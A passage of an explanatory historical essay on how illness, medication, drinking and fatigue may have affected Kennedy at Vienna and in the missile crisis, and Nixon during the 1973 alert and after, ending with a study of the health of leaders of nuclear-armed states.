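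Opioids can cause drowsiness and slow reactions, especially in people who are new to them. Steady users seem to do better. In *Neuropsychological effects of long-term opioid use in chronic pain patients* (2003), Robert Jamison and colleagues tested 144 people with low back pain before they started opioids and again after 90 and 180 days. Their scores on two timed tests of thinking improved. The study had no untreated group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the tests.

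Sedatives are harder to justify on a working day. Kennedy's sleeping pills, like Eden's, were barbiturates, which could have left him less alert the next morning. He also took Librium, a benzodiazepine, for anxiety. Benzodiazepines can make people sleepy and interfere with forming new memories.

The files list opioids (codeine, Demerol and methadone), the anxiety drugs Librium and meprobamate, barbiturates and the stimulant Ritalin. Altman and Purdum (2002) write in *In J.F.K. File, Hidden Illness, Pain and Pills* that Kennedy "variously" took these drugs, and the records cover eight years. It is uncertain how many medicines he took each day. Dallek counted up to eight, while Jeffrey Kelman, the physician who read the files with him, spoke of ten or twelve in PBS's *President Kennedy's Health Secrets*. Neither man published evidence that Kennedy took methadone or Librium in Vienna.

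### Eight doctors and no complete list

In 1961 Kennedy was seeing an allergist, an endocrinologist (a hormone specialist), a gastroenterologist, an orthopaedist and a urologist. He also had two White House physicians, Janet Travell and Admiral George Burkley, as well as Jacobson. A former Kennedy official recalled in The New York Review of Books that the doctors who travelled with the president "often violently disagreed".

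With that many doctors prescribing, each could choose a reasonable drug at a cautious dose, and the combination could still leave the patient groggy. In *Separate and combined psychopharmacological effects of alprazolam and oxycodone in healthy volunteers* (2012), James Zacny and colleagues gave 20 people a modest dose of an opioid, a modest dose of a benzodiazepine, both together, or a placebo. The combination impaired performance more, or for longer, than either drug did alone.

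One drug can also change the effective dose of another. Dallek lists phenobarbital among the treatments for Kennedy's bowel trouble. Phenobarbital makes the liver break down steroids faster, so a doctor who prescribed it for his bowels could have weakened the hormone treatment that kept him alive. Jacobson's mixtures often contained steroids, which would have raised his total dose. There is no evidence that either effect harmed Kennedy, but his endocrinologist couldn't have adjusted his treatment for doses he didn't know about.

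Side effects can also look like new illnesses. In December 1962 Jacqueline Kennedy told the gastroenterologist, Russell Boles, that antihistamines for food allergies were depressing her husband. Boles prescribed one milligram twice a day of Stelazine, an antipsychotic that doctors also used for anxiety. The president improved markedly within two days and apparently never took it again. Boles prescribed the drug more than a month after the missile crisis, although people sometimes place the episode during the crisis. Dallek's article may have encouraged the mistake, because its introduction mentions the antipsychotic in the same sentence as October 1962 and the article gives the date of the prescription only much later.

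In *Do too many cooks spoil the broth?* (1996), Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues examined the prescriptions of more than 50,000 elderly people in Quebec. The more doctors a patient had, the more likely the patient was to receive a risky combination of drugs. Patients with a single primary care doctor had a lower risk. Sicker people see more doctors and take more drugs, which may explain part of the link.

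For most of 1961, no doctor had sole charge of Kennedy's treatment. Burkley (1967) said in *George G. Burkley, Oral History Interview* that he worked at the White House for about two months before he met the president, and waited three or four months for full access to his medical history. That summer, Travell was injecting Kennedy's back with procaine, a local anaesthetic, two or three times a day. Burkley thought the injections did more harm than good and wanted to bring in an exercise specialist, Hans Kraus. He said Travell resisted until he threatened to call Kraus himself. By Burkley's account, Kennedy put him in sole charge in September or October, after the Vienna summit.

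### What the files leave out

Dallek and Kelman read the records over two days in the spring of 2002. They could take notes but not make photocopies. Most of the papers came from Travell, whose "Medicine Administration Record" tracked pills and injections. She kept it for her own use, so it is good evidence of what she and her colleagues prescribed.

Doctors disagree about what the X-rays in the files show. Kelman told Altman and Purdum that osteoporosis had fractured three of Kennedy's vertebrae. But in a passage of *John F. Kennedy's back* (2017) quoted by Health Imaging, the neurosurgeons Glenn Pait and Justin Dowdy report that the best late films, from March 1962, show no such fractures. Both sides accept that Kennedy was in serious pain.

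Dallek said the files contained "nothing, nil" about Jacobson, so everything about Jacobson's injections comes from other sources. Readers of Dallek's article can easily miss this because a sentence about the Travell records leads straight into a list of doctors that includes Jacobson.

Jacobson treated actors, writers and singers with mixtures of vitamins, steroids, animal tissue and amphetamine. Peter Carlson's HistoryNet account draws on Jacobson's unpublished memoir, which covers his first treatment of Kennedy in September 1960, the Vienna trip and later visits. Jacobson was proud of his famous patient and wrote the memoir after losing his reputation, so he had strong reasons to exaggerate.

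But other records confirm that Jacobson saw Kennedy often. Secret Service records show that he visited the White House 34 times in 1961 and 1962. The biographer Laurence Leamer used Jacobson's expense accounts to work out that the doctor spent 36 days with the president between mid-May and mid-October 1961. Jacqueline Kennedy confirmed in 1972 that Jacobson had treated both her and her husband.

Kennedy's endocrinologist, Eugene Cohen, also knew about Jacobson's stimulating injections. *A Kennedy Biographer Assesses the Dallek Disclosures*, Leamer's reply to Dallek on History News Network, quotes a letter that Cohen sent to Kennedy in November 1961. Cohen warned that the injections were not for people who at "any split second may have to decide the fate of the universe". In June 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had the FBI examine vials of the mixture. Leamer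 doesn't say what the FBI found.

Burkley contradicted all this in 1967, when he said that no doctor treated the president without his knowledge. He may not have known, at least about the first half of 1961. He also called Kennedy "an essentially normal, healthy male" who slept well and whose adrenal trouble was never a problem, which the prescription records make hard to believe. His denial is therefore weak evidence against the Secret Service records and Cohen's letter.

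### The injection before Khrushchev arrived

According to Jacobson, he flew to Europe on an otherwise empty Air France plane that the White House had chartered. In Vienna, Kennedy told him that Khrushchev was on his way and asked him to make sure his back gave no trouble. Jacobson then gave Kennedy an injection. Later writers have added details, some with very little evidence.

| Claim | Source | Strength |
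|---|---|---|
| Jacobson went to Vienna | His memoir and press reports from 1972 | Good; biographers generally accept it |
| He injected Kennedy just before the meeting | His memoir | Plausible, but he is the only witness |
| The injection contained amphetamine | His usual practice, which he admitted in 1972 | Likely, at an unknown dose |
| He gave it 45 minutes beforehand | Owen, citing Dallek's biography | No firmer than Dallek's source |
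| It went into a vein | Owen's inference from a later request | Weak |
| Kennedy had daily injections for the month before | A talk by Owen in 2008 | Doubtful; conflicts with the memoir |

The Travell files don't mention Jacobson, so Dallek's biography can't have taken its account of the injection from them and doesn't add medical evidence to the memoir. Time's *Medicine* and the New York Times investigation it summarised in December 1972 don't add any either. They made Jacobson's practice public and reported that he was in Vienna, but they didn't establish what was in the syringe that day.

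Owen's claim that Kennedy's Vienna injection was intravenous rests on one remark. Owen (2008), in *A J.F.K. Footnote*, says that before a concert in November 1961 Kennedy asked Jacobson to repeat the Vienna treatment. Owen infers that the Vienna injection differed from the usual one and was therefore intravenous. The difference could just as well have been a larger dose or another mixture. Yet History News Network's *JFK's drug addictions almost caused nuclear war* quotes Owen telling an audience as fact that the injection was intravenous.

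The claim of daily injections for a month is even harder to accept. In Carlson's retelling of the memoir, Jacobson first treated Kennedy during his presidency only about a week before the flight to Europe. Jacobson gave favoured patients doses to inject themselves, so Kennedy could have had more injections than the visits suggest, but nobody has shown that he did.

### Two bad days in Vienna

The talks took place on 3 and 4 June 1961. On the first day, Kennedy and Khrushchev argued for hours about capitalism, communism and colonial rule. Charles Bohlen, an American diplomat who was there, thought Kennedy was wrong to let Khrushchev draw him into a debate about Marxist theory. On the second day, Khrushchev threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights of access to West Berlin. Kennedy answered that the United States would defend the city. Afterwards Kennedy told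 the journalist James Reston, "He just beat the hell out of me," and Khrushchev called Kennedy weak when he returned home.

In her 2007 book, McDermott uses Vienna as her main example of Kennedy's impairment. She argues that his pain and illness, and the drugs he took for them, made him less able to deal with Khrushchev. There is some evidence for this. Kennedy had hurt his back planting a tree in Canada in May and was using crutches in private. He was getting procaine several times a day, and he was probably taking an amphetamine from a doctor who kept no records that Kennedy's other doctors could see.

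In his biography, Dallek suggested that Kennedy lost his edge as Jacobson's injection wore off during the first afternoon. This fits the effects of stimulants, which can leave people tired and low as they wear off. It fits the timetable less well, because the second day went worse than the first, and there is no good evidence about what Kennedy took on the second morning. Among other biographers, Michael Beschloss saw no evidence that the injections hampered Kennedy, while Barbara Leaming wrote that he did himself no favours "by facing Khrushchev on speed".

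Politics can explain much of the outcome. Six weeks earlier, Cuban forces had crushed the Bay of Pigs invasion by exiles, which the CIA had organised and Kennedy had approved. Khrushchev had good reason to think he could bully the new president. Brinkley notes that Kennedy also suffered a series of defeats in Congress that spring. Kempe (2011), in *Berlin 1961*, calls him "inadequately prepared and insufficiently fit", and inadequate preparation alone might have been enough to produce the outcome. The mistake Bohlen complained about was tactical, and a healthy but inexperienced president could have made it too.

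Khrushchev was also difficult for anyone to deal with. A year earlier, at a summit in Paris, he had insulted Eisenhower, who had far more experience than Kennedy.

The best evidence against a simple drug explanation is Kennedy's talks with the French president, Charles de Gaulle, in Paris just before Vienna. They went well, even though his back was just as bad, Travell was giving him procaine, and Jacobson injected him before one of the meetings. The Vienna injection may have been stronger, but the most obvious difference is that Khrushchev, unlike de Gaulle, was trying to humiliate Kennedy.

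It is also unclear whether Kennedy's judgment failed in Vienna. He argued badly and looked weak to Khrushchev, but on Berlin he held to existing policy. Reporters saw him bounding down the steps to greet his guest, and Bohlen, in criticizing him, did not describe him as rambling or confused. Beschloss thinks Khrushchev's low opinion of Kennedy contributed to the decision to put missiles in Cuba. If so, the meeting did great harm, whether the cause was amphetamine, inexperience or the Bay of Pigs.

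Jacobson's drugs probably don't explain the Bay of Pigs invasion. According to HistoryNet, he didn't treat Kennedy between the 1960 campaign and May 1961, and the invasion was in April. Kennedy was already taking steroids and many other drugs by then, but senior military and intelligence officials who didn't have his illnesses had also supported the plan.

### Thirteen days in October

Kennedy's health improved after Vienna, though not at once. On 27 August 1961, Travell noted that Kennedy cried out so loudly during an injection that his wife came in from another room. That autumn, Kraus told him that he would become a cripple unless he gave up the injections and exercised. Kennedy began three exercise sessions a week in a small White House gymnasium. Burkley said that Kennedy had only about three procaine injections after that. By April 1962, Burkley and Kraus were calling his general condition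 excellent.

Kennedy was still taking many medicines when the missile crisis began on 16 October 1962. According to Dallek, Travell's records show that he took drugs for bowel spasms, antibiotics for urinary and sinus infections, salt tablets, and increased doses of hydrocortisone and testosterone. On 2 November, after the worst of the crisis had passed, he took another 10 milligrams of hydrocortisone, a sensible precaution for someone without working adrenal glands, before reporting to the public on the removal of the missiles.

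Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings, so historians can hear how he reasoned, which they can't do for Eden. Dallek judged from the recordings that the medicines were "no impediment to lucid thought", and that Kennedy might not have been able to function without them.

The course of the crisis supports him. On the first day, Kennedy leaned towards bombing the missile sites. Within a few days he chose a naval blockade instead, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers had planned to retaliate if this happened, but he held back. He had dropped his first idea and then departed from an agreed plan, which is what stressed and sleepless people in experiments find hardest. The historian Sheldon Stern, who studied the tapes for *Averting 'The Final Failure'* (2003), also found Kennedy more cautious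 than most of the men around him.

Dallek's judgment has limits. When he made it, he knew about the medicines and knew that the crisis had ended peacefully. Kennedy controlled the recorder and knew it was running. It is also much easier to hear whether someone follows an argument than whether he is slightly too confident. Altman and Purdum report that Kennedy sometimes complained of grogginess, though they don't say he did so that October.

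Leamer complained more broadly that the files gave a "skewed, incomplete picture" because Jacobson was missing from them, and he called it absurd to suppose that illness and amphetamines had no effect on the presidency. But he too wrote that Kennedy "acted magnificently" in the missile crisis, so his objection is to Dallek's wider conclusion that Kennedy's health played no significant part in his successes and failures. In History News Network's collection of reactions, *Dallek and Kennedy*, the columnist Peggy Noonan makes a similar point about Vienna, while Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen says he never saw the president incapacitated. Sorensen also says he didn't know how ill Kennedy was, so he probably wasn't looking for small changes.

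Nobody has shown that Jacobson injected Kennedy during the crisis. Jácome Roca writes that Jacobson was no longer part of the medical group by then, but the evidence is less clear. Jacobson's White House visits continued into 1962, and in December of that year Kraus threatened to go public if he heard that Kennedy had taken "another shot", which suggests that Kraus wasn't sure the injections had ended for good.

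### The same man, sixteen months apart

Kennedy was taking many medicines and a raised steroid dose during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, yet the crisis did not go badly. A long list of drugs is therefore poor evidence of impaired judgment by itself. Historians also need to know what each drug was for, how much the leader took and whether anyone was keeping track.

It is much harder to show that the missile crisis went better than Vienna because Kennedy's treatment had improved. By then he had less pain, fewer injections and one doctor in charge. But he also had sixteen more months of experience, had learned from the Bay of Pigs to distrust confident advice, and held the stronger military position around Cuba. With only two events and this many differences between them, nobody can work out how much each difference mattered.

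The tasks were different too. In Vienna Kennedy had to answer a hostile opponent on the spot, through interpreters. If a drug made him irritable or slow for an hour, nobody could repair the damage. In October he had six days to consult advisers in private before he announced the blockade, and almost another week before Khrushchev gave way. He had time to reconsider a bad idea, and his advisers could talk him out of it. So the tapes show that a heavily medicated president could deliberate well over several days, but not that he would have chosen well if he had been woken at night and had fifteen minutes to decide.

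Owen goes much further and says that if the missile crisis had happened in the summer of 1961, it would have ended in a nuclear exchange. Kennedy faced a dangerous crisis that summer, over Berlin. He was in the worst pain of his presidency, and Jacobson was seeing him about once a week. In July Kennedy called for more troops and money, which raised the tension. But when East Germany began to wall off West Berlin on 13 August, he decided that a wall was better than a war and did not try to knock it down. Berlin was a different problem from missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy may have been lucky, but his restraint that August is hard to reconcile with Owen's prediction.

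## Nixon's drinking and exhaustion in 1973 and 1974

In October 1973, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union, Richard Nixon's advisers put American forces around the world on alert while he stayed in his private rooms at the White House. Nixon was fighting to keep his presidency during Watergate, the scandal that began with a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices in June 1972 and grew as investigators uncovered his efforts to hide the White House's part in it. He resigned on 9 August 1974. There is good evidence that he sometimes drank too much in his last year in office and that his aides worked around him, but very little that he made a grave military decision while drunk.

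### What alcohol does to attention, aggression and risk

Alcohol strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main calming chemical messenger, and weakens that of glutamate, its main stimulating one. In *Alcohol Myopia* (1990), the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs argued that drinking narrows attention to whatever is most obvious, so a drunk person notices an insult but overlooks the reasons for letting it pass. Their theory resembles Easterbrook's theory of arousal, but it also predicts that alcohol will calm people if something harmless holds their attention.

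Peter Giancola and Michelle Corman tested the prediction in *Alcohol and Aggression* (2007) with a game in which men could give electric shocks to an opponent who didn't exist. Drinkers who had to follow squares lighting up on a screen gave milder shocks than drinkers without that task, and even than men who had drunk a placebo. If this applies to an angry president, changing the subject or putting off the decision may do more good than arguing with him.

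In *Effects of Alcohol on Human Aggression* (1990), Brad Bushman and Harris Cooper concluded from 30 experiments on men who drank socially that alcohol makes people more aggressive on average. But when Tiffany Ito, Norman Miller and Vicki Pollock combined 49 studies in 1996, they found that the gap in aggression between drunk and sober people shrank under strong provocation, because sober people retaliate too. A furious reaction to an attack on American forces is therefore weak evidence that a president has been drinking.

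Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether alcohol makes people take more risks. In *Alcohol effects on human risk taking* (2004), Scott Lane and colleagues found that larger doses led people to choose the riskier of two options more often. Luca Corazzini, Antonio Filippin and Paolo Vanin found no such change in *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol* (2015), though their drinkers became more impatient and less generous.

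Tiredness makes the effects of alcohol worse. In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997), Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found that after 17 hours awake, 40 volunteers did as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, which is over the legal limit for driving in many countries. Jim Horne, Louise Reyner and Paul Barrett tested the combination in *Driving impairment due to sleepiness is exacerbated by low alcohol intake* (2003). Twelve young men drove a simulator after a short night's sleep, a small amount of alcohol, or both. They drifted out of their lane most after both, but didn't feel any sleepier than after the short night alone.

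Like alcohol, the barbiturates that doctors commonly prescribed as sleeping pills at the time strengthen GABA, and a dose that is safe by itself can stop someone's breathing if they have been drinking. Former aides said that Nixon sometimes took sleeping pills, but there is no daily record of his medicines like the one Travell kept for Kennedy. He also seems to have had a low tolerance for alcohol. Snopes' *Did Richard Nixon order Nuclear Strike On North Korea While Drunk?* cites the Watergate reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, who wrote that people close to Nixon knew he couldn't handle more than one drink. So a few witnesses' reports of slurred speech are weak evidence of how much he had drunk, which nobody measured.

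### "Loaded" on 11 October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Four days later Nixon's vice president, Spiro Agnew, resigned over a corruption case. At 6:35 p.m. on 11 October, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state and national security adviser, telephoned him to report that Israeli forces had advanced 20 kilometres into Syria. *When a 'Loaded' Nixon Confused Syria and Egypt During Yom Kippur War* (Green, 2019) quotes the transcript. Nixon was pleased, said this was about as far as Egypt, and added: "You have been up there haven't you. You can look across the desert."

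Later that evening Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, rang to say that the British prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted to speak to the president. Kissinger asked whether they could refuse, saying, "When I talked to the president he was loaded." Scowcroft suggested saying that Nixon was unavailable, and Kissinger said he would be free in the morning. Green puts this call half an hour after the first, but Snopes puts it at 7:55 p.m. and CBS News just before eight, so the gap was about 80 minutes.

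Kissinger's remark that Nixon was "loaded" is the best piece of evidence about Nixon's drinking in office. The State Department's *Sources for the Foreign Relations Series* explains that these transcripts came from secretaries' notes and tape recordings, so the words don't depend on anyone's memory. Kissinger had spoken to Nixon that evening and was talking privately to a colleague who didn't need an excuse. But he had only heard Nixon's voice, and "loaded" could mean anything from tipsy to incapable.

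The rest of the first call was fairly lucid. Nixon discussed four possible replacements for Agnew and agreed with Kissinger that Gerald Ford was a "safe" choice. He nominated Ford the next day. A man who has had a couple of drinks can muddle a sentence about the desert and still discuss the vice presidency soundly. The only known consequence was that Heath had to wait.

### The night of 24 October

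The alert came almost two weeks later, and popular accounts often conflate the two evenings. Heeley, in *Nixon's Drunken Run-Ins With the Bomb*, places the "loaded" remark in the middle of the nuclear crisis and describes Nixon as passed out drunk while his advisers dealt with it. The remark was made on 11 October, so it isn't evidence of Nixon's condition on the 24th.

By 24 October Israel had surrounded Egypt's Third Army despite a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had arranged. That evening the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed to Nixon that the two countries send troops to Egypt together. If the Americans refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

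The timetable below combines documents from Burr's *The October War and U.S. Policy* (2003) with archival notes from the Nixon Library's *October 24, 1973* and the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 10 p.m. | The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, dictates Brezhnev's letter to Kissinger |
| 9:50 p.m. | Kissinger talks to Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, by telephone |
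| 10:30 p.m. | Kissinger, Haig, Scowcroft, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, CIA director William Colby, Admiral Thomas Moorer and an aide begin a meeting that lasts until 3:30 a.m. |
| 11:41 p.m. | Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, orders US commands to DEFCON III |
| 11:55 p.m. | A message in Nixon's name goes to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat |
| 5:40 a.m. | A reply in Nixon's name, which he has not seen, reaches the Soviet embassy |

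DEFCON is a scale of military readiness on which 5 is normal and 1 is war. Burr explains that level 3 put nuclear-armed units on their highest peacetime alert, while level 2 would have made them ready for imminent use. Officials at the meeting also alerted an airborne division and ordered aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean.

Burr writes that Nixon was overwhelmed by Watergate, did not see Brezhnev's letter until the next day and "played no part in policy discussions that evening". He adds in a footnote, citing the historian Raymond Garthoff, that Nixon had apparently been drinking heavily. In his memoir *Years of Upheaval* (1982), Kissinger recalled asking Haig whether to wake the president and getting a curt "No", which he took to mean that Nixon was too distraught to take part. Nixon had sounded extremely agitated on the telephone earlier that evening and had talked about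 enemies who wanted him dead. Congress had just begun impeachment proceedings. Drink, distress and exhaustion could each have kept him away, but there is more direct evidence of distress than of drinking.

Nixon said he had taken charge. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), he wrote that when Haig told him about the letter, he asked for a meeting to plan a firm response and thought "even the shock of a military alert" might be needed. On 26 October he told reporters that he had ordered the alert shortly after midnight, a statement Dobrynin (1973) noted that day in *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig*. But Moorer had sent the order at 11:41 p.m. Nixon's version also conflicts with Kissinger's account of the call to Haig, and he badly needed to look in command. He may have misremembered the time by half an hour, and he may have spoken to Haig at some point, but the advisers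 probably decided on the alert without him, and he took responsibility for it afterwards.

If Nixon didn't make the decision to order the alert, his condition can't have distorted it, but his absence may have affected the outcome. On 20 October, while Kissinger was in Moscow, Nixon had sent him instructions to work with Brezhnev on imposing a peace settlement on both sides. Kissinger thought this would wreck his bargaining position and ignored the instructions. Brezhnev's letter four days later also proposed joint action, though with troops, so Nixon might have answered it more warmly than Kissinger did. Nixon's memoirs suggest the opposite, but he wrote them after the alert had appeared to succeed.

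### How well the advisers judged it

The advisers were sober, but they may not have chosen well. Burr calls the alert an American overreaction to a Soviet overreaction. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Kremlin's discussions, said later that nobody in the Politburo intended to send troops or expected a military response. Brezhnev had added the threat himself to pressure Washington. Kissinger told a Chinese envoy the next afternoon that the threat was a bluff, but years later he argued that the United States couldn't have risked assuming so.

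Besides the letter, the advisers had reason to worry about intelligence that the Soviet Union was delivering nuclear weapons to Egypt, which was included in CIA briefings that JTA reported on after their declassification. According to a 2018 opinion piece in CounterPunch, only Kissinger believed the Soviets were ready to intervene, and Schlesinger, Colby and Moorer opposed the alert. By Burr's account, however, the participants agreed that the letter required a stern answer. Moorer sent the alert order, whatever doubts he and the others may have had.

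Some details suggest haste. Kissinger expected the alert to stay secret, but it was soon in the news. Dobrynin complained to Haig that the White House had telephoned him almost every hour that night to ask Moscow to wait for a reply, without mentioning the alert. The reply didn't mention it either, so the Soviets learned of a signal meant to deter them from American radio reports, with no explanation. Kissinger had just come back from Moscow and Tel Aviv, and had taken a call at four in the morning on the 23rd about renewed fighting. He was almost certainly short of sleep. Experiments on sleep loss suggest that tired people may be worse at revising a plan, but nothing here proves that fatigue caused these mistakes.

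Brezhnev's answer was conciliatory, and the crisis eased within days. Nixon's aides continued to smooth things over. After Nixon boasted about his handling of Brezhnev at the news conference on 26 October, Haig called Dobrynin and said he had just told the president that his remarks were "very much overdrawn" (transcript in National Security Archive, *TELCON General Haig / Amb. Dobrynin*, 1973).

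### Schlesinger's precautions in the summer of 1974

Nixon's aides had to decide which of his remarks to take seriously. In March 1974, Haig told Kissinger that Nixon had joked about using the nuclear "football" on Congress, and advised Kissinger not to take the president too seriously, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Kissinger tapes reveal Nixon drunk during crisis*. A military aide carries the football, a briefcase that lets the president order a nuclear strike from anywhere.

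Schlesinger later said that in July 1974 he told General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to report every White House order to him at once. He had heard from Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, until recently the head of the navy, that Nixon had sounded out the chiefs the previous Christmas about military support for keeping him in power. He also worried that General Robert Cushman, the Marine commandant and a former Nixon aide, might send troops to the White House if the president asked. Taylor, writing for the Warfare History Network, collects the main testimony about these precautions.

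History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* rejects the story. Its author found no documents to support it and no other official who confirmed it. Brown's message to commanders on 8 August asked for more vigilance, while Schlesinger's messages the next day were routine statements of loyalty to the new president. Moorer called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous", and General Bruce Palmer thought it insulted people in uniform. The article argues that by August Nixon was a broken man who had accepted that he would have to leave office.

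The rebuttal to Schlesinger's story is convincing on whether Nixon planned to use force, but much weaker against the story's other claim. We have Zumwalt's report only second-hand. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Kissinger recalled Haig mentioning on 2 August that paratroopers from the 82nd Airborne might have to surround the White House to protect Nixon. But Haig agreed with him that the idea was nonsense and said he was only passing on what people were discussing. The New Republic's account, based on interviews with White House officials just after the resignation, says Nixon wavered for days over whether to resign, but it doesn't mention any plan to use troops. It also reports that in July Nixon refused an adviser's suggestion that he defy the Supreme Court, destroy the White House tapes and then resign.

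The rebuttal is weaker on whether Schlesinger gave the instruction. Taylor quotes two other officials who supported Schlesinger. Brown said that the secretary "had a responsibility to raise these sort of matters". Admiral James Holloway, Zumwalt's successor, remembered Brown coming from Schlesinger's office with shaking hands and reading out notes. A spoken instruction in July might not have left any trace in the August messages, and Moorer had retired at the start of July. No document from the time has confirmed these recollections, but Schlesinger probably did say something of the kind, out of a fear that seems to have had little basis.

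The witnesses also disagree about what Schlesinger asked for. He said he wanted orders to go through him, which was the normal chain of command. Holloway remembered him asking that none of the chiefs carry out any order unless all of them agreed, which would have given a handful of officers a veto over the president.

### North Korea and Cambodia

The most alarming story about Nixon's drinking is among the least well supported. On 15 April 1969 North Korea shot down an American spy plane, killing 31 people. Anthony Summers and Robbyn Swan's *The Arrogance of Power* (2000) quotes George Carver, a CIA specialist on Vietnam, as saying that Nixon "became incensed and ordered a tactical nuclear strike", and that Kissinger persuaded the Joint Chiefs to do nothing until the president sobered up.

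The story of the drunken order is unproven. Snopes found no other evidence for it and declined to rate it. Carver had died in 1994, so nobody could question him when the book came out. Heeley repeats Carver's words as fact and correctly adds that officials gave Nixon nuclear as well as conventional options. But military staffs prepare options that presidents never order, and Nixon didn't retaliate at all. Kissinger is also unlikely to have restrained him, since he favoured a conventional air strike that week, although he could have wanted to bomb an airfield and still have opposed using a nuclear weapon.

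People sometimes confuse this story with a real nuclear alert six months later, when Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces for two weeks in October 1969. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified files could not establish why. He may have wanted to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate, or to deter a Soviet attack on China. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs complained afterwards that he didn't know the alert's objectives. The alert may have been dangerous, but nothing suggests that Nixon was drunk throughout it.

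McDermott's 2007 book links the bombing of Cambodia to Nixon's impairment, but the timing weakens this claim. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for the bombing in February 1969. Nixon approved it, postponed it, and didn't let it begin until 18 March, after weeks of argument among his advisers. Kissinger supported it, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected mainly to keeping it secret. The bombing continued in various forms until Congress stopped it in August 1973. Impairment on one evening can't explain a policy that lasted more than four years and that healthy colleagues also wanted.

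The stories of heavy drinking fit better with a separate decision, the ground invasion of Cambodia in April 1970. Nixon was certainly short of sleep on the night of 8 May, when he made about fifty telephone calls and then went to the Lincoln Memorial before dawn to talk to student protesters, but by then American troops had been in Cambodia for more than a week. Abrams had also recommended that operation, although Laird and the secretary of state had serious doubts. Drink or fatigue might have made Nixon quicker to dismiss those doubts, but nobody has shown that it did.

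### Aides in the president's place

An impaired president who can act alone may give a disastrous order before anyone stops him. If aides step in to prevent this, unelected people may end up making the decision. Most of the evidence from 1973 concerns the second danger.

Much of what the aides did was probably harmless, and Nixon may have expected it. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff until April 1973, wrote in *The Ends of Power* (1978) that he learned to ignore some of Nixon's angrier orders. An aide who waits until morning to act on an angry order gives the president a chance to think again, and the president can always repeat the order. Putting off Heath's call was a similar delay.

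Kissinger went further, often for policy reasons. History News Network's *New book says Kissinger kept Nixon in the dark* reports Dallek's finding that Kissinger delayed telling Nixon about the outbreak of war on 6 October to keep him from interfering. The same day, he urged Haig to keep Nixon in Florida to avoid "any hysterical moves". Two weeks later he ignored Nixon's instructions about a joint settlement because he disagreed with them. The instructions were clear and reasoned, whatever their merits, and there is no sign that Nixon was drunk when he dictated them. This makes it harder to trust Kissinger and Haig as judges of whether Nixon was fit to attend on the 24th.

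The meeting without Nixon and the order to raise the readiness of American forces that night pose separate legal questions. CounterPunch argues that the National Security Act of 1947 required Nixon to name in writing who would lead the meeting, and that no such letter exists. The Act said only that in his absence the president "may designate a member of the Council to preside". Accounts also differ on what kind of meeting it was. The White House called it a meeting of the National Security Council, while State Department records called it a meeting of a crisis committee. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, called it a "curious little rump NSC meeting". In any case, the council only advises. Schlesinger and Moorer could probably raise the forces' readiness on their own authority, since the order didn't send anyone into battle.

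The letter to Brezhnev is harder to defend. It rejected a Soviet proposal and warned of "incalculable consequences", in the name of a president who hadn't read it. Unless Nixon had given Haig some general approval, nobody in the room had the authority to send it. If the aides thought Nixon was incapable, they had no easy lawful way to set him aside, because the Twenty-Fifth Amendment's procedure for doing that against a president's will requires a vice president, and Congress hadn't yet confirmed Ford. But they could have woken Nixon, read him the letter and recorded his answer. If he was too drunk or upset to give one, at least seven people would have known for certain.

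The intervention may have been both a safeguard and a breach of the law. It kept a distraught man away from a nuclear crisis, but also hid from Congress, the allies and Moscow who was running American policy. Schlesinger's precaution in 1974 was similarly mixed. Asking to see every order for troops upheld the chain of command, but asking officers to hold back a nuclear order would have meant asking them to break the law, because only the president could authorize one. Many people would want officers to disobey a drunk president, but the same officers could then block a sober president whose decision they disliked.

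## What comparisons across many leaders show

Historians write about Eden, Kennedy and Nixon partly because each was ill, medicated or drinking during a crisis. To find out whether such leaders usually make worse decisions, researchers need many cases, including healthy leaders and crises that ended well. The larger studies show that serious illness is common among leaders and that rulers close to death are more likely to lose power. They don't show that ill leaders make worse decisions, and one large study found no decline in economic growth under dying leaders.

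### Fifty-one leaders of nuclear-armed states

Nick Wilson, George Thomson and Matt Boyd studied 51 dead leaders of the nine countries with nuclear weapons in *The Frequently Impaired Health of Leaders of Nuclear Weapon States* (2025). They used biographical data to list each leader's health conditions, and judged whether ill health might have contributed to their leaving office. Eight leaders died in office of chronic disease, five of them from heart attacks or strokes, according to the University of Otago, where Wilson works. Another 15 left office alive but had confirmed or possible health problems that may have hastened their exit. These 23 leaders are 45% of the sample.

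The study's abstract gives the eight deaths as 17% and the 15 departures as 38%, but neither percentage fits a total of 51. The researchers probably first excluded three or four leaders who died in office of other causes. Assassins killed Kennedy, Indira Gandhi and Yitzhak Rabin, and Pakistan's Zia ul-Haq died in a plane crash. Excluding them would leave 47 or 48 leaders, and eight is 17% of either number. Subtracting those eight deaths would leave 39 or 40, and 15 is 38% of either number.

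The 45% includes only leaders whose health ended, or may have ended, their time in office. Kennedy is in neither group, despite his Addison's disease and back pain, so the share who were seriously ill must be higher. But some of the 15 may have left for purely political reasons.

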